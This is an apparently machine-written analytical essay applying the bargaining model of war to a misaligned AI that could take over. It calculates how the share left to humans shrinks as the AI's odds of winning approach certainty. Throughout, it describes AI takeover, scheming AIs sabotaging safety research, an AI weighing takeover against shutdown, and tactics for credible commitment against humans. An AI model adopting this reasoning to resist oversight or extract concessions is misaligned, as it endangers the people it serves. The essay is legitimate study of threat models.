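# How a negotiated human share shrinks as AI takeover odds approach certainty

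## The bargaining model of war and its use for AI takeover

The bargaining model of war in political science treats war as a failed negotiation. Two sides that dispute something of value can fight over it or divide it. Because fighting harms both, there is normally some division that each would prefer to a fight. Political scientists built the model for states, but scholars have more recently applied it to humans and a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with what humans want. The philosopher Simon Goldstein describes his paper *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (2025) as the first careful analysis of whether these two would fight. If such an AI could attempt a takeover, seizing control from humans by force, humans would have a reason to offer it a share of what they hold in exchange for peace. Scholars can use the model to work out what share the AI would accept and how much humans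 would keep.

### Fearon's puzzle

The standard version goes back to the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which starts from the fact that wars are costly but still recur. Scholars had explained this in three ways: leaders are sometimes irrational, leaders enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens bear its costs, or war can be rational even for leaders who count every cost. Fearon took up the third explanation and argued that most versions of it were incomplete. Showing that a leader expects to gain more from a war than it will cost is not enough, because both sides would have done better to agree on the war's outcome beforehand, without fighting. This holds even if the costs are small and the winner's gains are large. A rational explanation of war therefore has to identify what kept the two sides from reaching that agreement.

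Fearon proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, there is always an agreement that is better for both sides than war. Many historians and political scientists had assumed that rational states can reach a deadlock in which no such agreement exists. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of the formal theory of conflict, gives an easily checked example in which each side receives a share equal to its chance of winning. A side with a 70% chance of winning everything gets 70% for certain, which is as much as it would win on average by fighting, and it avoids the losses from the fight. The other side gets 30% and benefits in the same way.

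Fearon found two explanations convincing for why wars still happen. One is private information, where a side knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other does not, and has reasons to bluff. The other is a commitment problem, where a deal both sides prefer to fighting fails because one of them cannot be trusted to keep it later. He also allowed that some disputes might be over things that cannot be divided, though he found this less persuasive.

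### The terms, and an evenly matched example

The resources at stake in a takeover dispute are those that come with control of the world, including land, energy, computing hardware, factories, and the institutions that direct them. The model sets their total to 1. The human share, h, is the fraction humans keep under a settlement, and the AI gets the remaining 1 − h. The win probability, p, is the chance that the AI would win a war against humans for control. Otherwise humans win, so their chance is 1 − p. The winner takes everything that is left after the war.

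The amount left after a war depends on the destruction rate, d, which is the fraction of the resources that fighting destroys. Suppose the two sides are evenly matched, so the AI's chance of winning, p, is 0.5, and war would destroy a fifth of the resources. The winner would get the remaining 0.8, so each side would expect 0.4 on average from fighting.

That figure is each side's reservation value, the least it will accept in a settlement. The AI can expect 0.4 from fighting, so it has no reason to take less. Humans will not take less than 0.4 either, which caps the AI's share at 0.6. Any human share from 0.4 to 0.6 is therefore acceptable to both sides, and this is the bargaining range. Its width, 0.2, is the surplus, the fifth that war would have destroyed and that the two sides together save by not fighting.

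Where they settle in the range depends on bargaining power, which is a side's ability to capture the surplus through patience, commitment or the right to make the last offer. Bargaining power is separate from p, so a side could be strong in a war and still negotiate poorly.

In Fearon's model, each side instead bears a cost of fighting whether it wins or loses. The AI's cost is c_A and the humans' is c_H, both as fractions of the disputed resources. In his example, two people can split $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance at the whole sum. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so both would accept any split that gives each of them between $30 and $70. Both examples use a figure of one fifth of the prize, but the range is twice as wide in Fearon's because both people pay the $20.

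The choice between these versions matters more as the odds become lopsided. A destruction rate reduces only the winner's prize, so a side that is sure to lose bears no cost from war, whereas in Fearon's version it still does. The running example from here on uses Fearon's version, with a cost of 0.05 for the AI and 0.15 for humans. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

Fearon also points out that the model measures the costs of war relative to the stakes. If two states have little to gain from beating each other, their costs count as large even when neither expects much damage. Conversely, when an AI could gain control of the world, even severe damage can be small relative to the value of that prize.

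### What a settlement could contain

Proposals so far are more modest than dividing up the world's resources. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein (2026) argue that mismatched goals put humans and human-level AI systems in strategic competition. Under present law, they say, both sides are likely to be stuck in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best move leaves both worse off than cooperation would. Here the best move for each is to permanently disempower or destroy the other, even though the conflict would be very damaging. They propose giving AI systems private-law rights that corporations already have, namely the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. An AI with these rights could own its share and add to it by trade.

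Other proposals are closer to compensation. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* centers on offering compensation to a misaligned AI that helps make later AI systems safe to deploy. In an example from *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, developers ask a scheming AI they have withdrawn from use to point out where its copies secretly sabotaged safety research, and promise it resources to spend after superintelligence arrives. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* also suggests offering AIs alternatives to working for humans. Goldstein considers a territorial settlement that would give AI systems a physical state in a place such as Antarctica.

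By accepting any of these, the AI gives up its chance p of controlling everything. In return it gets a certain share and avoids both the losses from fighting and the risk 1 − p of defeat, after which humans might well shut it down. Some terms would leave it worse off than fighting. If the settlement includes an off-switch or a limit on self-improvement, the AI also gives up some of its ability to fight later, which changes the odds the bargain was based on.

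### What the model assumes

Baliga and Sjöström list the usual simplifications: two unitary actors, a perfectly divisible resource, no misperceptions, and war as a costly lottery that ends the game. Economists and political scientists have relaxed each of them in at least one model. Five assumptions matter most for a settlement with an AI.

The bargaining model assumes two unified parties. Humanity is not one negotiator, and "the AI" may be many copies and variants of several systems. Goldstein replies that AI systems do not need a government to fight a war. They need enough collective decision-making to amass power, which a single superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical weaker agents or a union of different systems could have. He also notes that most wars today are civil wars, which do not require two states. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*,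 assumes even less, requiring only that the human and AI populations can have different preferences, that each can affect how well the other does, and that the division between them depends on what each would get if cooperation broke down. None of this requires formal negotiations or a view about the inner life of AI systems.

The parties' goals conflict in that each wants more of the same resources. Goldstein expects this mainly because AI systems learn their goals indirectly in training, so those goals may differ from the intended ones, and because almost any goal is easier to reach with more power and resources. The simplest form of the model also treats every unit of resources as equally valuable to its holder. The calculation later drops that simplification for an AI with diminishing returns, which values each further unit less than the last.

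The bargaining model assumes that the resources in dispute can be divided. Fearon thought this assumption less demanding than it looks, because side payments can even out an awkward split and a lottery can replace a compromise. He notes that Mafia families have drawn lots for construction contracts to avoid wars among themselves. Money, energy and computing power are easy to divide between humans and an AI, but control over the AI's own development is harder. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on a right to self-improve, because even a limited right shifts power toward the AI.

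The model assumes that both sides know the odds. If each of Fearon's two people were certain of winning the $100, each would value the fight at $80, and no split could satisfy them both. The calculation drops this assumption when humans have to make an offer without knowing how strong the AI is.

The last assumption is that the terms are enforceable. It is probably the least realistic of the five, because no court or police force can make both humans and a powerful AI comply. The AI may doubt that humans will hand over what they promised, and its credibility estimate, q, is the probability it assigns to their doing so. Humans have to wonder whether the AI will still honor the agreement once it is stronger, and at that point the calculation drops the enforceability assumption too.

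### Goldstein's case for human-level AI

Goldstein accepts the model but doubts that it gives much reason to expect peace with AI. The argument works only if both sides agree on the odds and trust the bargain, and he thinks both conditions are unusually likely to fail. He names three causes of war.

The first is information failure. Benchmark scores do not convert into chances of victory, there are no past wars between humans and AI to learn from, and the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Humans may also be so sure that AI systems will stay docile that they put their own chance of winning at 1, which would make them hard to bargain with.

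Shifts in power are the second reason bargaining can fail. AI capabilities grow with more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and AI systems that improve other AI systems could speed up this growth. Humans who expect their position to weaken have a motive to fight before it does.

The third cause is a shortage of focal points. These are obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between soldiers and civilians, that let enemies limit a war without negotiating. Goldstein illustrates the problem with a game. If both sides hold back, each gets 0.4; if both wage total war, each gets 0.1; and if only one holds back, it gets nothing while its opponent gets 0.3. Holding back is the best choice only for a side that expects the other to do the same. AI systems may have no cities or civilians, so humans may have nothing comparable to spare in return for AIs sparing theirs.

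This last cause does not fit the bargaining model as neatly as the other two, because it mostly explains why a war would escalate after it began. If both sides foresee the escalation, they expect a war to destroy more, which increases the surplus that a settlement would save. Taken alone, the prospect of total war therefore gives both sides more reason to settle.

Goldstein limits this analysis to AI systems that have goals conflicting with those of humans, can reason strategically, and are roughly as powerful as humans. He leaves out much weaker systems because they would pose little risk, and much stronger ones because bargaining theory would not help us understand them, just as it does not help us understand a person stepping on an anthill. He remarks that conflict causes smaller losses as the gap in power approaches its extreme.

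He does not develop the remark, and it combines two claims that might not both hold: that the stronger side becomes almost certain to win, and that it loses almost nothing by fighting. An AI could be nearly sure of victory and still expect humans to do a lot of damage before they lose. Mohseni gives a reason to expect the two to go together, which is that the more an AI can produce, the smaller the fraction of its output any given damage represents. But Mohseni presents this fall in relative damage as an assumption of the model, not a result.

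Most other writing on deals with AI also stops before this point. Mohseni reports that Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable systems, which may need nothing from humans and face no risk in attacking them. A summary of *Making deals with early schemers* by one of its authors concedes that AI systems powerful enough to take over "probably won't want to accept this kind of deal."

That leaves open the case in which humans would most need a settlement. If p rises to 0.99, dividing the resources by the odds alone gives humans 1%, and less as the AI gets stronger. Anything more has to come from what the two sides save by not fighting. How much of that saving can humans still claim when p is close to 1, and is an AI's war cost of 0.05 enough to secure them a worthwhile share?

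## Calculating which human shares both sides would accept

The calculation starts with each side's reservation value, which is what it expects to get from a war. A war gives the AI all the resources with probability p and nothing otherwise, an average of p. The AI loses c_A to the fighting whoever wins, so war is worth p − c_A to it. Humans get the resources with probability 1 − p and lose c_H either way, so war is worth 1 − p − c_H to them.

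In the running example, war costs the AI 0.05 and humans 0.15, so a war at even odds is worth 0.45 to the AI and 0.35 to humans. These add up to 0.80, leaving 0.20 as the surplus.

### Turning two reservation values into one range

The AI's 0.45 is a share for the AI and the humans' 0.35 is a share for humans, so they cannot yet serve as the two ends of one range. Both have to become limits on the human share, h. Under a settlement the AI gets 1 − h, and it accepts when

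1 − h ≥ p − c_A, which rearranges to h ≤ 1 − p + c_A.

Humans get h, and they accept when

h ≥ 1 − p − c_H.

At even odds, the AI therefore accepts any human share up to 0.55, and humans accept any share of at least 0.35. Both sides strictly prefer settling to fighting at any share between these limits, and at each limit one side is indifferent.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Applications* (2023), a set of lecture slides on the bargaining model, derives the same limits from a single demand. One side demands a share x, and the other compares the remaining 1 − x with what it expects from war. If the AI demands 0.60 at even odds, humans accept because they keep 0.40, more than the 0.35 they expect from fighting. If the AI demands 0.70, humans fight because they would keep only 0.30. The AI would rather fight than settle for less than 0.45.

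In Fearon's formula, state A has a chance p of winning, and its share ranges from p − c_A to p + c_B, where B is the other state. If the AI is state A, subtracting each end of the range from 1 gives the human shares, so the AI's lowest share corresponds to the highest human share.

A share cannot be more than 1 or less than 0, so each limit needs a correction. The upper correction matters only when the AI is weak. If p is below c_A, the AI expects to lose more from a war than it gains, and humans can keep everything. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell calls a state dissatisfied if it prefers fighting to the present division. In the running example, an AI that holds nothing becomes dissatisfied once its chance of winning passes 5%. For an AI that already holds 0.30 of the resources, the threshold is 35%, and humans don't need to offer it more until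 its chance passes that level.

The lower limit, 1 − p − c_H, must be corrected when the AI is strong. If the humans' chance of winning, 1 − p, is smaller than their cost of fighting, c_H, war has a negative expected value for them, and they would do better to hand over all the resources than to fight. This can happen because the cost can include losses outside the disputed resources, such as lives. A settlement cannot take more than all of the resources, so the lowest acceptable human share is then zero. The complete range runs from the larger of 0 and 1 − p − c_H to the smaller of 1 and 1 − p + c_A.

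### The range as the AI's odds improve

For costs of 0.05 and 0.15, the limits at five levels of win probability are:

| Win probability (p) | War is worth to the AI | War is worth to humans | Lowest human share | Highest human share | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
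| 0.99 | 0.94 | −0.14 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 1.00 | 0.95 | −0.15 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

At first, each percentage point that the AI gains in win probability lowers both ends of the range by one point, so the width stays at 0.20, the sum of the two costs. When p reaches 1 − c_H, which is 0.85 here, the range runs from 0 to 0.20 and the lower end can fall no further. The upper end keeps falling as p rises, so the range narrows.

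Raising the humans' cost of fighting lowers the smallest share they would accept but doesn't change the largest share the AI would concede. At even odds, raising the humans' cost from 0.15 to 0.50 widens the range from 0.35–0.55 to 0–0.55, which adds only settlements that are worse for humans. At p = 0.99 the same increase has no effect, because the lower limit is already zero. Raising the AI's cost from 0.05 to 0.10 adds 0.05 to the highest human share in every row.

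Much of the surplus also stops being negotiable. At p = 0.99, the two sides together still gain 0.20 by avoiding war. But war is worth −0.14 to humans, so they gain 0.14 from avoiding it even if they give up all the resources. The AI cannot take that gain from them by demanding more. Only the other 0.06 is negotiable, and how much of it humans get depends on bargaining power.

The highest human share is the humans' chance of winning plus the AI's losses from fighting. At even odds, those losses account for 0.05 of the 0.55, or about a tenth. They account for a third of the highest share at p = 0.9 and five sixths at p = 0.99. As p rises, the highest share therefore depends less on the humans' chance of winning and more on how much a victorious AI would lose in the fight.

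A takeover might not end with one side holding everything. MIT OpenCourseWare notes that p can also stand for the proportion of the resource that a side would hold after a war, and that the expected values are the same. On that reading, p = 0.99 describes an AI that would reliably get 99% of the resources and leave humans 1%. The human shares both sides would accept still range from 0 to 0.06. At p = 1, humans would hold nothing after a war on either reading.

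### The limit at certain victory

When p equals 1, the upper limit 1 − p + c_A reduces to c_A. An AI that is certain to win can take everything at a cost of c_A, so it will accept a human share no larger than that. If c_A is 0.05, humans can get at most 5% of the resources.

The upper limit approaches this figure gradually. It falls from 0.15 at p = 0.9 to 0.06 at p = 0.99, and then by only another 0.01 at certainty. Near certainty, it is therefore more important to estimate the AI's cost accurately than humans' chance of winning. If humans' chance of winning is 0.5% instead of the estimated 1%, the limit drops from 0.06 to 0.055. If the AI's cost is half the estimate, the limit drops from 0.06 to 0.035.

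Mohseni reaches the same limit in a model that contains no war lottery at all. In the relevant case the AI does not care about humans and needs nothing from them. If it leaves humans a share x, its output is proportional to 1 − x. If bargaining fails, it has all the resources but loses a fraction γ of its output in the conflict, which leaves 1 − γ. The AI therefore prefers agreement only when x is less than γ, and γ plays the same role as c_A. (Mohseni also uses the letter p, but for the AI's bargaining power, and that has no effect on this limit.)

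His more general result gives an AI a second reason to concede something, which is that it may depend on human help. An AI that would lose 10% of its output without that help, and another 5% in a conflict, would accept leaving humans up to the combined 15%, as long as that share was enough to keep them helping. An AI that needs no help but has a 10% chance of losing a war would accept the same maximum, because the risk of losing is also added to the damage from the conflict. The running example leaves out dependence on humans, so its limit of 0.05 applies to an AI that no longer needs them.

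Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, assumes that a takeover attempt succeeds. The AI earns a reward r in each period it operates, and it values a reward 99% as much if the reward comes one period later. If it stays under human oversight, it risks being shut down in each period. If it takes over, it removes that risk but loses a one-time amount C. With a 1% chance of shutdown per period, continued oversight is worth about 50r to the AI and takeover is worth 99r − C. Takeover is therefore better for the AI unless C is more than about 49r, nearly half the value of control without the risk of shutdown. The comparison leaves out the losses humans would suffer.

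Saklakov compares takeover with life under human oversight, not with a negotiated share, but the example can show what a settlement would have to provide. Suppose C is 5r, roughly 5% of the value of control, so that takeover is worth 94r. For continued oversight to be worth as much, humans would have to cut the chance of shutdown from 1% per period to about 0.06%. An AI that is sure to win and loses only 5% by fighting will accept peace only if it gets almost everything it would get from victory, which here means almost complete security from shutdown.

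### When the losses come out of the prize

Powell uses the version of the model that has a destruction rate, d, in place of fixed costs. Fighting is worth p(1 − d) to the AI, because it has a chance p of getting the remaining 1 − d. It is worth (1 − p)(1 − d) to humans. Converting the AI's figure into a limit on the human share, as before, gives a range of

(1 − p)(1 − d) ≤ h ≤ 1 − p(1 − d).

The two ends always differ by d. The lower end can never be negative, so this version does not need a separate floor at zero.

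Goldstein also uses this version, but he misstates the range as p(1 − d) to (1 − p)(1 − d). These are the two sides' reservation values, each measured as that side's own share, so B's must be subtracted from 1 to give the upper limit on A's share. In one of his own examples, side A has a 30% chance of winning and a war would destroy 20% of the resources, so fighting is worth 0.24 to A and 0.56 to B. His formula would allow A any share from 0.24 to 0.56. But if A took 0.50, B would be left with 0.50, less than the 0.56 it expects from war, and would fight. The most B will let A have is 1 − 0.56, or 0.44. The error doesn't affect his argument there, which requires only that some range exist.

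The ranges below use destruction rates of 0.05, which matches the AI's cost in the running example, and 0.20, which matches the two sides' combined costs.

| Win probability (p) | Human shares with fixed costs of 0.05 and 0.15 | Human shares with d = 0.05 | Human shares with d = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.35–0.55 | 0.475–0.525 | 0.40–0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.05–0.25 | 0.19–0.24 | 0.16–0.36 |
| 0.90 | 0–0.15 | 0.095–0.145 | 0.08–0.28 |
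| 0.99 | 0–0.06 | 0.0095–0.0595 | 0.008–0.208 |
| 1.00 | 0–0.05 | 0–0.05 | 0–0.20 |

With destruction, the range approaches 0 to d as the AI's victory becomes certain. Its width stays at d, while the fixed-cost range shrinks from 0.20 to 0.05. Destruction reduces only the winner's prize, so the AI's expected loss is pd and humans' is (1 − p)d. With d at 0.20, each side's expected loss is 0.10 at even odds. At p = 0.99, the AI's is 0.198 and humans' is 0.002. When the AI is almost certain to win, almost all of the expected damage is to its own future property, so it will give humans a share to prevent that damage.

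Confusing the two versions can therefore produce a large error. In the running example, the two sides would lose a total of 0.20 in a war, but humans bear three quarters of that, and their losses don't affect which shares the AI would accept. The highest human share at certain AI victory is therefore 0.05. Using the combined loss as the destruction rate would wrongly give 0.20. If the destruction rate is set to the AI's own loss, the two versions give almost the same highest share near certainty, 0.06 and 0.0595 at p = 0.99.

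### Which kind of cost to use

The choice between fixed costs and the destruction version depends on who bears the loss after the war. Fixed costs fit losses that a side bears whether it wins or not. For the AI this could be computing power spent on fighting instead of its goals, and for humans it includes deaths. The destruction version fits damage to the things in dispute, such as data centers, power stations and factories, because only the eventual owner bears that loss. MIT OpenCourseWare lists both among the costs of war between states, which use up money, troops and aircraft and ruin the territory they are fighting over.

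Whether the fixed-cost or the destruction version fits better depends on how the war would be fought. Goldstein suggests that AI systems may care little about territory, and that a conflict with them may be mainly digital, over crucial information or control of large parts of the internet. Such a war could leave most land and factories intact, so the fixed-cost version would describe it better. The destruction version would fit a long struggle in which humans tried to wreck the AI's hardware and power supply.

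A real takeover attempt would probably involve both kinds of loss. Fighting is then worth p(1 − d) − c_A to the AI, so the highest human share it would accept is 1 − p(1 − d) + c_A. If the AI is certain to win, this equals d + c_A. For example, if a war would destroy a tenth of the resources and the AI would also lose 0.05 regardless of the outcome, an AI that was sure to win would concede up to 0.15. The two terms have to cover different losses, so a data center that the AI loses in the fighting should be counted in only one of them.

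Neither version includes losses that the AI suffers only if it is defeated. Both treat defeat as getting nothing, but an AI might regard deletion as considerably worse than surviving with no resources. If the difference is worth 0.50 to it, the value of fighting falls by 0.50 times its chance of losing, which is 0.25 at even odds, 0.05 at p = 0.9 and 0.005 at p = 0.99. Threats about what humans would do to a defeated AI can therefore raise the human share substantially when the war would be close, but they add almost nothing once the AI is nearly sure to win. A loss that the AI suffers whether it wins or loses lowers the value of fighting by its full amount at any odds.

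### A range can exist and still contain very little

A bargaining range remains even when one side is nearly certain to win. Fearon's proof covers every value of p from 0 to 1. He picks a margin smaller than either side's cost of war and considers settlements that give state A a share within that margin of its win probability, excluding shares below 0 or above 1. Both sides prefer each of these settlements to war. At p = 1, this leaves only the lower half of the range. In the running example the margin can be anything under 0.05, so the proof guarantees settlements in which the AI gets between about 95% and 100%.

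This proves that peace is possible, but it sets no minimum on what humans keep, and one of the settlements it guarantees gives them nothing. Humans and an almost unbeatable AI can therefore both have reason to avoid war even if humans lose nearly everything in the negotiation.

The gain from peace is a poor guide to the human share for the same reason. At p = 0.99, the best settlement humans could get gives them 6% of the resources, worth 0.06 to them, while a war is worth −0.14. Settling therefore improves their position by 0.20, but most of that improvement, 0.14, comes from avoiding a loss. At even odds, the best available settlement also improves their position by 0.20, but they would keep 55% of the resources.

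In the standard model, when both sides know all the relevant facts, a state that is content with the present division always prefers a concession to a war, however large the concession. Powell finds this hard to square with history. By his account, Britain went to war in 1939 as it became more certain that Hitler was an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy. Days before the war, the British Foreign Secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East, he saw no way of accommodating him. Powell looks for the explanation in commitment problems. Humans who faced a demand for 95% of the resources might refuse for similar reasons, even though the calculation favors accepting, because they doubted that the AI would leave them the other 5%.

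A narrow range also limits what a settlement can contain. MIT OpenCourseWare observes that war can result when the sides are fighting over something indivisible that is worth more than the range. Suppose an asset worth 0.10 has to go entirely to one side. At p = 0.9 humans could keep it, because the AI will accept a human share of up to 0.15. At p = 0.99 the AI would fight rather than let them have it. This still does not lead to war in the running example, because humans would give up the asset to avoid fighting. A lottery could leave them with a chance of keeping it. A 50% chance of keeping an asset worth 0.10 is worth 0.05 on average, which the AI would accept even if it were certain to win.

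## Predicting where in the range the settlement falls

At p = 0.9 in the running example, both sides prefer any human share between 0 and 0.15 to a war, but this does not determine which share they will agree on. In a simple game devised by the mathematician John Nash, each side names the share it wants without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to 1 or less, each side gets what it asked for. Otherwise, they fight. An AI that expects humans to ask for 0.10 does best to demand 0.90, and one that expects them to ask for 0.02 does best to demand 0.98. Humans likewise do best to ask for whatever the AI leaves. Any division in the range is therefore stable once both sides expect it.

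Baliga and Sjöström note that if each side prefers war to getting nothing, the game has another stable outcome, in which both sides demand everything and fight. In the running example, humans no longer prefer war to getting nothing once p passes 0.85.

Predicting a single share requires an additional rule about how the negotiation works. The standard rules give answers from the bottom of the range to the top.

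### When one side makes a final offer

In an ultimatum, one side proposes a division and the other can only accept it or fight. The responding side gets its reservation value, the smallest share it would accept instead of war. If the AI makes the final offer, humans get the bottom of the range, which is zero both at p = 0.9 and at certain AI victory. If humans make it, they get the top of the range, 1 − p + c_A, which is 0.15 at p = 0.9 and 0.05 at certain AI victory.

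These predictions assume that a refusal leads straight to war, but both sides would often do better to keep talking. Suppose the AI is certain to win and demands everything, and humans refuse but offer it 0.97. Fighting is worth 0.95 to the AI, so it would lose 0.02 by carrying out its threat. Humans would lose even more by carrying out an ultimatum of their own. If they insist on 0.05 and the AI refuses, fighting leaves them at −0.15, which is worse than giving up everything.

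A final offer therefore works only if the side making it can commit to fighting when the other side refuses. The AI's commitment would be easier to believe than the humans'. If a takeover attempt were certain to succeed, the AI would lose at most 0.05 by fighting instead of accepting a share in the range, while humans would lose at least 0.15.

### When the two sides split the surplus

Nash's bargaining solution selects the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without an agreement, which in this case is a war. If every unit of resources is worth the same to its holder, the product is largest when the gains are equal. Each side then gets its reservation value plus half the surplus, so the human share is

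h = (1 − p − c_H) + (c_A + c_H)/2 = 1 − p + (c_A − c_H)/2.

At p = 0.9 this gives humans 0.05 and the AI 0.95. War would have been worth −0.05 to humans and 0.85 to the AI, so each gains 0.10 by settling. At p = 0.95 the formula gives humans zero, although the AI would still accept a human share of up to 0.10. Above p = 0.95 the formula gives a negative number, so humans get nothing.

The human share reaches zero before the AI is certain to win because war would hurt humans more than it would hurt the AI. When the AI is certain to win, humans who give up all the resources still gain 0.15 by avoiding war, while the AI gains only 0.05. To make the gains equal, humans would have to hand over another 0.05, which they do not have.

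With fixed costs, an equal split of the surplus leaves humans something at certainty only if the AI's cost is larger than theirs. If the costs in the running example were reversed, humans would keep 0.05. Protecting people from the effects of a war also becomes as useful as threatening the AI with damage. Cutting the humans' cost from 0.15 to 0.05 raises their share at p = 0.9 from 0.05 to 0.10, without changing the highest human share the AI would accept. Mohseni proves a related result, that in his model the agreed human share never rises when conflict becomes more costly for humans.

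The destruction version gives a different answer. There, humans get (1 − p)(1 − d) from a war, and adding half the surplus gives

h = (1 − p)(1 − d) + d/2.

With a destruction rate of 0.20, humans get 0.18 at p = 0.9 and 0.10 at certainty. With a rate of 0.05, they get 0.12 and 0.025. At certainty, the AI would bear the whole loss from war, so it gives humans half that amount to avoid fighting. Under Nash's solution, whether the model uses fixed costs or destruction can therefore determine whether humans get anything.

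The two sides may not be equally good at bargaining. Let b be the AI's bargaining power, measured as the fraction of the surplus it captures. An equal split corresponds to b = 0.5, and the general formula with fixed costs is

h = 1 − p + c_A − b(c_A + c_H).

In the running example, this is 0.15 − 0.20b at p = 0.9 and 0.05 − 0.20b at certainty. Humans therefore get nothing if the AI has at least three quarters of the bargaining power at p = 0.9, or at least one quarter at certainty. In the destruction version, humans keep (1 − b)d at certainty, which is zero only if the AI has all the bargaining power. With d at 0.20 and b at 0.9, they keep 0.02.

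### When they take turns making offers

Real negotiators can usually answer an offer with a counteroffer. In the alternating-offers model, one side proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or waits a short time and proposes a different one. Both sides lose by waiting because they value a share less the later it arrives. If they are equally impatient and the delays are short, they agree immediately on a split very close to half each.

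Now suppose the AI can break off the talks and fight after it turns down a human offer. At p = 0.5, war is worth 0.45 to it, less than the half it can get by continuing to bargain, so its threat to fight is not credible and humans still get half. At p = 0.9, war is worth 0.85, so the AI would rather fight than accept half. Humans have to offer it 0.85, but no more, because that is all it could get by fighting.

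Economists call this the outside option principle. A side's alternative to a deal matters only if it is worth more than the side would otherwise get from bargaining, and in that case the side gets just the value of the alternative. For humans facing an AI that is at least roughly their equal, this means a share of

h = min(1/2, 1 − p + c_A).

Humans get half until p reaches 0.55 in the running example, and from then on they get the top of the range. Their share is 0.15 at p = 0.9 and 0.05 at certainty, the same as if they had made a final offer. (If p is below 0.35, war is worth more than half to humans, and the principle gives them that value instead.)

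The AI gains little from its turns to propose. If it is certain to win a fight and demands a share of 0.98, humans can refuse, wait for their turn and offer 0.95. The AI will accept because it would get no more by fighting. When the wait is short, humans lose almost nothing by refusing, so the AI cannot get much more than 0.95.

Greater patience also does little for an AI that is close to certain to win. Each side's discount rate is how fast a future share loses value to that side. With very short delays and no option to fight, the AI's share is the humans' discount rate divided by the sum of the two rates. If the humans' rate is four times the AI's, the AI gets 80%. But an AI that is sure to win can get 95% by fighting, and patience would get it more than 95% only if the humans' rate were over 19 times its own.

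This favorable result for humans assumes that the AI can attack only after it has refused a human offer. If it can also attack as soon as humans refuse its own demand, an AI that expects to get 0.95 in the next round has no reason to wait, since fighting gives it 0.95 now. Humans who foresee this may accept a demand for everything, because a war is worth −0.15 to them. The model then no longer guarantees them the top of the range. This is a serious weakness, because a real AI could probably attack at any time.

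The principle is also less secure in theory than it looks. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea study a seller who can trade with one of two buyers. Suppose one buyer values the item at 100 and the other at 60. The principle predicts that the seller will sell to the first buyer for 60, because the second buyer provides an alternative worth more than half of 100. Abreu and Manea find support for this prediction when strategies depend only on the current state of the negotiation. If strategies can also depend on earlier moves, patient players can settle on any price from 50 to 100, and they may waste time before agreeing. The same range of outcomes need not appear in a takeover dispute, because the AI's alternative is a war with a fixed value, while the seller's is another negotiation.

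### Why the predictions disagree

The table compares the predictions. "Nash" means an equal split of the surplus.

| How the negotiation works | Human share at p = 0.9 | Human share at p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes the final offer | 0 | 0 |
| Nash, fixed costs of 0.05 and 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Nash, destruction rate of 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.025 |
| Nash, destruction rate of 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Alternating offers, AI can fight after refusing an offer | 0.15 | 0.05 |
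| Humans make the final offer | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The two ultimatum predictions differ only in which side can commit. Nash's solution and alternating offers differ in what they assume happens while there is no agreement. If any delay risks collapsing the talks into war, it makes sense to measure each side's gains against what it would get from war. A standoff in which automated weapons are on alert and an accident could start the fighting is an example. If talks can continue peacefully until somebody decides to fight, war matters only to a side that would actually choose it. A long negotiation with an AI that humans have contained, but that could break out, is closer to this case.

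Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested these two treatments against each other. Economists had often put outside options directly into Nash's solution as the payoffs from disagreement. For example, if two people are dividing 100, and one could walk away with 30 and the other with nothing, this conventional method gives the first person 30 plus half of the remaining 70, or 65. The outside option principle gives that person 50, since 30 is less than half. If the first person could walk away with 60 instead, the conventional method gives 80 and the principle gives 60. In the experiment, the principle performed well compared with the conventional method.

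That result supports the more generous prediction for humans, but other experiments fit the theory less well. *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Murnighan, 1993) tested combinations of discount factors, outside options, first movers and chances that the talks would end. The data largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, and the outcomes were often inefficient. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this. The predictions were still of some use, because behavior tended to differ more between conditions when the predictions did.

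Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) included cases closer to that of an AI likely to win. Their subjects earned the payoffs they would receive if bargaining failed, and about a quarter of the time one person's payoff was more than half of the sum available, so an even split would have left that person worse off than no deal. The subjects bargained either by making simultaneous demands or in an unstructured negotiation, and they responded less to their bargaining position than theory predicts. If an AI did the same, humans would keep more than their position warranted. But the people in these experiments may have had ideas about fair division that a misaligned AI might not share.

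### Which side the circumstances favor

Speed helps most when a negotiation rewards early commitment. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that if each side knows the least the other will accept, the first to make a firm offer wins, because the other must then accept or lose the deal. An AI that plans and acts much faster than human governments could commit first. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that advanced AIs could also make credible commitments that humans cannot, for example by fine-tuning themselves or delegating later decisions to a successor with suitable goals.

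The post is about AIs bargaining with each other, but one of its examples would also work against humans. In it, an agent commits to demanding everything if it can prove that the other side would eventually give in, and to accepting no less than half otherwise. At p = 0.99, humans would rather give up everything than fight, so an AI that could predict their decision would demand everything. Humans might try to protect themselves by refusing to learn what the AI has committed to, since a commitment cannot influence someone who does not know about it. The post also describes this tactic and the risk that the other side might copy it. For an AI's commitment to be credible, humans must be able to verify it, which might require interpretability tools that examine a model's internal workings.

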